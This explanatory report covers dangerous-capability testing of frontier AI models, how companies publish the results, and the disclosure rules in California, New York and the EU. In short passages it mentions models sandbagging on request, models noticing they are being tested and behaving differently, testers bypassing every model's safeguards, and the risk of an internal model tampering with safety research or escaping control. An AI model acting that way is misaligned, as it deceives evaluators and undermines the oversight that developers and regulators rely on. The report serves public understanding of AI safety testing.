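# Publishing Dangerous-Capability Test Results and Testing AI Models with Governments

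## What is a dangerous-capability evaluation, and who sees the result?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. The companies that build the most capable models, and a few governments, run these tests before release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. Safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and filtering what it writes, stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks.

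The tests are necessary because developers cannot fully predict what a general-purpose model will learn. A model trained to write good software may also be good at breaking into it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of how to look for such abilities. It separated what a model is able to do from what it tends to do, and advised developers to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that the model itself pursues harmful ends. "Extreme" meant damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

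Their list of worrying abilities had nine entries, including deception and political strategy. Companies now generally focus on fewer. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve companies' policies and names three common concerns: biological weapons, which many companies group with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones; cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research, which could speed up the arrival of still more capable systems. Some companies also test for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself onto other servers and earns the money to keep running. Testers use "autonomous action" mostly to mean automated AI research and replication.

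### The kinds of test

The cheapest test is a set of questions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, has a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates or equivalent experience score 38%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that models first exceeded that score in 2024 and have since scored well above it. A high score is evidence of knowledge, but it doesn't show whether that knowledge would get anyone through a laboratory procedure.

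Agent tasks test more directly what a model can do, by giving it tools, such as a command line, and having it finish a job by itself. In "capture-the-flag" challenges, for instance, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of the expert-level challenges. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

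Each of those challenges tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens in sequence, so testers also use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. "The Last Ones", a range from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates a corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts. The range had no human defenders, though, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

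The most direct evidence about misuse comes from trials with human participants. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

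That is only weak evidence of no effect, because just nine participants finished. The statistical range runs from a large hindrance to more than a doubling of success. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but that range also includes no effect. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

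By contrast, when AISI tested written plans instead of laboratory work, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. Both results can be true, because models may help a good deal with the plan and much less with the laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, they often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Later models may not make those mistakes, but a trial of 39 four-hour sessions is hard to repeat for every new model, so release decisions rely on the quicker tests.

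### Uplift, elicitation and removed safeguards

Both human studies measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other tools. This is why companies test for some dangers and not others. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends concentrating on severe harms for which a model is more useful than existing tools.

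The result depends on what the model's help is compared with. Under OpenAI's policy, the baseline is the tools available in 2021, and under Google DeepMind's, it is a world without generative AI. A company that compared each new model with the previous year's could find a small uplift every time while the total grew large.

A second complication is elicitation, which means using tools, prompts, computing budget or further training to draw out a model's full ability. Failing a test is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability, because a better-equipped tester might have got more out of it. Shevlane and colleagues recall that researchers greatly improved the performance of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, months after it appeared, simply by prompting it to reason in steps. The computing budget also matters. On AISI's cyber range, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million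 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and AISI expected it to do better still with more.

AISI also found that some models could deliberately underperform when told to, a behaviour called sandbagging, though as of December 2025 it had seen no model do so spontaneously in its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

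A simpler problem is that safeguards can hide what a model can do. A model that refuses every question on a virology test scores zero, whether or not it could have answered them. But AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, and a thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could try to remove the safeguards altogether. Testers therefore often want a version without refusal training or filters, to learn what the model could do if its protections failed. The participants in the laboratory trial, for example, used models without the usual safety classifiers, which are programs that screen for dangerous content. A separate test of the protected version can show what an ordinary user could get from it.

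### Thresholds and safety frameworks

A developer needs to decide in advance how it will respond to a bad result. Many have published their plans in a safety framework, a policy that identifies which abilities would be too dangerous to release without safeguards. These frameworks center on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back release.

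OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

A company could instead set a limit on the risk itself, such as an expected number of deaths, or on the computing power used in training. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) explains that capability became the usual choice because it is easier to measure than risk and a better guide to danger than computing power.

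No score translates directly into "meaningful help", so someone at the company still has to decide whether the results cross the line. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. They also note that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. How far outsiders can check that decision depends on what the company shows them.

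### Who sees the result

The developer's own staff see the prompts, the model's complete answers, the failed attempts and the unreleased model itself. Other audiences see less and need different things.

Government testers, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI (known since autumn 2026 as CAISSI), may get the model itself, in confidence, before release. They can run their own tests instead of relying on the company's, and they may know things about weapons or hostile hackers that no company does. Regulators mostly need documents, to check whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. Outside reviewers, such as academics, auditors and non-profits, can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. They may read a fuller version of the risk report, which gives an overall judgement of a model's risk based on test results and safeguards. Trusted partners are organisations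 allowed to use a powerful model before its general release. A software company among them wants to know which weaknesses the model can find, so that it can fix its products before then.

The public usually gets a system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. Some companies call it a model card.

For its protocol study, AISI published the general task, the figure of 4.7 and the margin of error, but to prevent misuse it does not disclose the details of its high-risk tasks. Readers therefore learn that models help, and roughly how much, without seeing a protocol for recovering a virus. Similarly, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic keeps a list of the specific weapons-related abilities that would trigger stronger protections, and shares it only with selected bodies such as AISI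 and the Frontier Model Forum.

Part of the reason is information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues point out that information can be dangerous even when it isn't a recipe. Showing that a new kind of attack is possible could prompt others to invest in it, and criminals can use a tester's clever elicitation method too.

Their other reasons have less to do with weapons. If a test's questions circulate online, they can end up in the next model's training data, and a good score from that model will mean little. Models that score higher on dangerous abilities also tend to be more capable in general, so a rival who sees the results early may rush its own release. As a compromise, Shevlane and colleagues suggested that developers tell each other only that a model has passed some high threshold, and keep the details until release.

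When a test is kept secret, outsiders cannot repeat it. In principles published by the UK AI Security Institute, the international network of government testing institutes asks evaluators to explain their methods and choices so that others can replicate the results. For the most dangerous tests, only people cleared to see the material can realistically do this. Companies also have commercial reasons to say little, so when a system card omits details, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company left them out because they are hazardous or because they are trade secrets.

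### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Several AI companies made the first widely shared promises in July 2023, when they accepted voluntary commitments announced by the Biden administration in the US. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to red-teaming, in which people inside and outside a company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour. This testing was to cover areas including biological and cyber risks and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with one another and with governments. They would publish a report on every significant new model, including dangerous-capability evaluations "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". The commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available.

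Governments took on a role in the testing in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries, the European Union and leading AI companies agreed that models should be tested for harmful capabilities both before and after release. Governments would ensure that external testing happened, and would share the results with other countries when they could do so safely. Britain launched AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, as its contribution.

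The statement set no deadline for companies to hand over a model and no penalty for refusing. Four major developers had agreed at the summit to open their systems to testing before release. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given AISI pre-release access.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, assess their models against them, and hold back any model whose risks they could not bring below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks before the following summit, in France in February 2025. In December 2025, METR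 counted ten of the original sixteen that had published one. Mistral, IBM and Samsung were among those that had not.

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also promised to share what they could not publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The commitments do not say who decides what is disproportionate or appropriate, which in practice leaves the decision with the company. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses the question this wording leaves open.

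## Which companies publish their results, and in what form?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all publish safety documents about their most capable models. In September and October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a major new model and published its safety documents the same day. These documents can be more than 100 pages long and include both test scores and the company's own judgements. The most important judgement is whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, which usually depends on more than the scores.

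The results may be spread across several documents. Anthropic and OpenAI publish most of theirs in system cards. Google DeepMind gives full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which its system cards rely on. In the Claude Opus 5.5 card, for example, the company takes its overall verdict on misalignment (the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions) from a risk report of the previous month.

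### What recent documents contain

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 with the model on 22 September. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and the model's own conduct, and includes some unfavourable results. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the public version's extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. In long conversations, it also handled requests about tracking people and running influence operations worse than its predecessor did.

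Anthropic has published long reports for some time. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the system card for the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025, had 122 pages, including 36 on tests for the most severe risks and two on outside evaluations. A separate 25-page report described the safeguards Anthropic added because the larger model might help someone develop a weapon.

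Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names two of its outside testers, METR and Frontier Design. According to METR (2026), its staff had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. They did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. METR took no payment and wrote the first draft of the summary in the model's card. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. In the card, Anthropic describes the outside findings as "consistent with" its own conclusion, which is accurate but is not an independent verdict.

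*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Anthropic's current flagship model, which the company sells in two forms. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone. Mythos is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research, which must apply for access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) went through the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, two days after the release. The card is organised much like the one for Opus 5.5, and has separate sections on tests by METR and by AISI.

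OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, a model released on 3 September 2026 and since followed by GPT-6.2 Astra, rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in the company's framework. *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway, with stronger protections. The announcement committed OpenAI to extra safeguards, so the company had a reason to avoid the rating if the evidence allowed, although calling a model dangerously capable also advertises how good it is.

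OpenAI (2026) keeps a dated list of changes in the card. On 22 September, it added results from updated versions of its alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. A card can therefore change after the release decision it supports.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, 7 to cyberattacks and 15 to harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour in damaging ways. Each part has a section on tests by independent outsiders. Other chapters cover AI research and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a model. In the part on weapons, Google also considers whether the model recognised the tests or deliberately underperformed.

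Google has published less about some of its other models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated list, has an entry for Gemini 4 Argon but no separate one for Gemini 4 Carbon, which outside testers were already rating in late October. The Argon documents may cover both models, but readers cannot tell from the list.

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, has also widened its reporting. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, gives methods and results for tests of weapons-related knowledge, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It also covers the model's tendency to comply with malicious requests and its potential to escape human control.

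Meta published a *Safety & Preparedness Report* for its Muse Spark model. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, treats such reports as a normal part of presenting a new model to the public. It adds that companies can still withhold the evidence that matters most to the release decision.

| Developer and model | Main document | Dangers covered | What readers get | Timing |
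|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2 | System card | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, misalignment, influence campaigns | Scores, verdicts with reasons, tests by METR and AISI | Within two days of release on 9 November 2026 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | System card, with a shorter safety overview | Cyberattacks and misalignment, among others | A "Critical" verdict on cyber, alignment results, a log of later changes | With the model, 3 September 2026 |
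| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Safety and security report, with a model card as summary | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | Assessments against thresholds, sections on outside testing | With general release, October 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | System card | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Methods and results for each kind of misuse | Card dated 7 April 2026 |

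The evidence on Chinese developers is older. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, and found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The comparison left out Alibaba and Moonshot, two other leading Chinese developers. It is a poor guide to what the four Chinese companies publish now, because they have had more than a year to change their practice.

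### How Anthropic reached a verdict on biology

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and applies the safeguards for that level, so it doesn't need to prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. The decision about CB-2 was harder, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached it.

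That conclusion relied on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier and decided fell short of CB-2. Across the biology tests, Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had counted against the earlier model. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts.

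Most of the argument is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. The company used both automated tests and exercises with people. In one automated test, the model had to analyse and design sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information. Anthropic compared its scores with those of people it had told to spend no more than two to three hours on the test. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50. That is far less than a specialist earns in two hours, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 could do with a larger budget.

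The exercises with people carried more weight. Experts and non-experts worked with the model on dangerous problems, and it failed to provide sound strategic judgement, expert-level ideas or technical advice with the right degree of confidence. A team would need these from a specialist, so they bear more directly on CB-2 than a quiz score does. But few people made the assessment, and only three experts gave feedback on how much the model helped with chemical weapons.

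In November, Anthropic had to decide again about Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from the card. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth elements. Graders then scored their reports and estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model.

Mythos 5.2 evidently saved a lot of time. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days without it (120 hours, assuming eight-hour days), compared with 8.4 days for the reports that teams had produced with Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same about the rare-earth scenario.

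The plans were much less impressive. No report in this series of exercises, with this model or an earlier one, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of small changes to existing work. The company concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

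Anthropic could report much larger time savings and still reach the same verdict because CB-2 depends on whether the model can replace a specialist's judgement, and a team that produces an infeasible plan in two days still lacks that judgement. However, the teams also reported serious problems with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic noted did not necessarily reflect the model's ability.

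Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not reached CB-2, but asked what higher score would have changed the verdict. This is a real weakness, because if Anthropic sets no score in advance, it can find a modest improvement in each new model and decide that it is not enough. At some point, a model may overcome the old failures all at once, and Mowshowitz doubted that the present method would reveal this beforehand.

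A test score can overstate or understate what a model could do in practice, so a fixed pass mark would not solve the problem. It would be more useful for the company to list the weaknesses that keep a model below the threshold and report on each one every time. Anthropic partly did this when it compared Opus 5.5 with the failures it had found in Mythos 5.1.

### The late and missing cards of 2025

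Companies published results on release day less reliably in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March, without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not explain why people were able to use the model before they could read the results. The card had still not appeared when Fortune published its article a week later.

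Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a preliminary document, followed on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. Google promised a detailed technical report once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one coming soon. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the card "meager" in Fortune and worried about Google's plan to publish a fuller report only once per model family. Further training for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity can make a model behave very differently, so a report on the original may not describe the specialised version.

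In May, Google updated the model card to separate the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It renamed the March version, which it had called "Preview", and gave that name to the May version. Readers then had to check the date as well as the name to know which version a test result described.

Google published a fuller account later, in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). It had tested the model's hacking ability with challenges at undergraduate, graduate and professional level, and with eight more covering skills such as reconnaissance and avoiding detection. The Future of Life Institute records that the model stayed below both of Google's cyber thresholds but crossed an early-warning level for the one on helping human attackers. Anyone deciding how closely to watch the new model could have used this information, but Google had not published it when the model was released.

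Google's practice has improved since. In November 2025, it published a separate report on its safety framework for Gemini 3 Pro. In it, the company explained how it imagined someone misusing the model to build a weapon, and admitted that its estimates of the resulting harm were highly uncertain because there was so little historical evidence. Google announced its next model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), before opening it to everyone on 13 October. The model card and the safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), carry the same date.

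OpenAI deliberately published no safety report when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It told Fortune that this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". This reasoning has some merit, because a weaker model should add little danger if the company has already tested a stronger one and found it safe enough. The voluntary commitments of 2023 also exempted weaker models.

The argument holds only if the new model is weaker at everything that matters, including dangerous tasks, and readers need some test results to check that. It also lets the company decide what counts as a frontier model. GPT-6 Astra's status was not in question, because OpenAI called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI published a card for it on the first day.

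xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the date 20 August, about six weeks later. Because that is when xAI last updated it, an earlier version could have appeared sooner. In the card, xAI groups the dangers under malicious use and loss of control, and it kept that division for Grok 4.20.

Meta published a model card with Llama 4 in April 2025. It was about as short as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and AI safety experts criticised both. Meta's later report on Muse Spark is at least a separate document about safety.

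### Models used only inside a company

A company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before the company releases it and publishes its model card, and some models are never released to the public. An internal model can do harm even if nobody outside the company uses it. In a risk document about Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers whether a model with broad access to an organisation's systems could tamper with them or influence the organisation's decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research.

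Anthropic published that analysis with some passages removed. It let its technical employees, including an internal team that looks for faults in the argument, read the removed passages, and it planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It asked the readers to say whether the removals were appropriate.

Anthropic also published results for a model that was not on general sale. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, when only selected organisations could use the model. The next day, Anthropic corrected several mistakes, including a quotation attributed to Mythos Preview that came from an older model. It also updated the findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report.

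OpenAI gave a shorter warning about Astra. Before the release, it published an assessment of the model's cyber abilities and remaining risks, and said that a group of testers would get access to the most advanced abilities first. It left the details of its tests to the system card. The public learned about a dangerous model before they could use it, but only once OpenAI was already preparing to sell it.

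Companies also publish some information about how much their models speed up their own research. This matters because a company whose models do most of the work of building the next ones could develop them faster than it can test them for safety. In the Argon report, Google says that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from start to finish, but that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with people still involved.

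Anthropic's disclosures are more specific. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and that the model was far from replacing its research staff. In early November, METR published its own study of the company. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

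Mythos 5.2 came out a few days later, and Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz had accepted the biology verdict but rejected this one. METR's central estimate was just below a doubling, but its range extended well above that, so the evidence did not settle whether Anthropic was right. In this case, outsiders could at least see how close the decision was, because METR had studied what was happening inside the company and published its estimate.

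## What does the law require companies to disclose?

Companies began publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily, but the law now requires versions of both. The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under all three laws, companies set most of their own thresholds and tests, and the public can expect at most a summary of the results.

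### California's SB 53

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can reach the threshold by training an existing model further. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

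The law concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It covers three ways a model could contribute to that harm: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The list does not include helping a human hacker, which companies test for extensively, or automating AI research.

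California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses its capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of using models internally. The state does not set the thresholds itself. The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public version may be out of date for up to a month.

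For each new or substantially modified model, the developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it makes the model available to outsiders. Smaller frontier developers need only give basic facts, such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. A system card counts as a transparency report if it contains the required information.

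A company does not need a transparency report for a model that only its staff use, and lending a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not trigger the duty either. But every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

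Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow enough that if a model broke into another company's network without permission, the developer would have to report it only if someone was hurt, the harm reached the catastrophic scale, or the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The reports are confidential, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about them.

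SB 53 allows a developer to redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The description should help readers tell whether the removed material was hazardous or commercially secret. But the law requires only summaries, and leaving a detail out of a summary is not redaction, so a company does not have to disclose the omission.

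The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A company commits a violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are also violations, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so smaller companies that ignore their duties under the law face no fine under that clause.

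Late amendments weakened the bill. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, added the good-faith exception and removed assessments of internal models from the material that companies had to publish. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry.

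### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It closely follows California's law, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The two laws set the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, define catastrophic risk the same way, require the same main public documents and allow redactions on the same grounds. A company that complies in California has therefore already done most of what New York requires.

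The New York State Senate's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the differences from California's law. It gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. Developers report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office must agree to any alternative schedule for summaries of internal risk, whereas in California the company only has to announce one.

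Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and contacts for officials. Developers share the cost of running the scheme. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day. More serious violations, such as failing to publish a safety framework, carry fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

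New York's new office can write rules and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no such general power. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers or require third-party audits. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities.

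### The EU's AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers smaller models and companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and a developer can argue that a model above it does not belong in the category. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

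Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer must also keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, for the AI Office. This office is the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and it can test models itself. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but not the results of dangerous-capability tests.

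The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show compliance another way. The code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, lists four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

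A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework within five business days of confirming it. By the day it releases a model, it also provides a model report explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. If the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report, it may send the full report up to 15 business days later. The model report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

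The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make their safeguards less effective. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. In California, by contrast, the public always gets a summary, but the state does not automatically receive the fuller evidence behind it.

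A signatory to the code has two days to submit an initial incident report for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health or property. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### One new model under all three laws

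Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its staff start using Heron in January 2027, and the company releases it in California, New York and the EU on 1 March. The company has signed every chapter of the EU code.

| Document | Required by | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the computing threshold | EU | Within two weeks of meeting it or knowing that it will | The Commission |
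| Disclosure statement | New York | Before Heron is developed, deployed or operated there | The state office, which publishes a list of companies that have filed |
| Safety framework | California, New York | Already online, with changes published within 30 days | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Safety framework, full version | EU code | Within five business days of confirmation | The AI Office |
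| Summary of risks from internal use | California, New York | Every three months, or on another schedule | Each state's responsible office |
| Transparency report or system card | California, New York | By 1 March | Everyone, apart from redactions |
| Model report | EU code | By 1 March, with a possible delay of 15 business days | The AI Office; everyone may get a summary |
| Technical documentation | EU | Kept up to date and supplied on request | The AI Office |
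| Summary of training content | EU | By 1 March | Everyone |

If Heron did unexpectedly well on a virology test, the public might learn only that the company had assessed biological risk and judged it acceptable with safeguards. The AI Office would also get the company's argument for that judgement and some of Heron's answers. State officials in California and New York would receive a separate summary if the company had assessed catastrophic risk from its own staff's use of Heron. If the company sent such summaries every three months, the officials might not receive this one until after Heron's release.

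If the company's revenue were $300 million instead of $2 billion, it would have to give the American public only basic facts about Heron, not a framework or test results. Its EU duties would stay the same. If it had used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Heron, neither state law would apply, but the model would still be well above the EU's threshold.

The potential fines differ even more. For this company, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $60 million, while California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, or 0.05% of revenue.

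### Where the laws stand in December 2026

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) that OpenAI denied this. The group could not sue under SB 53 because only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty.

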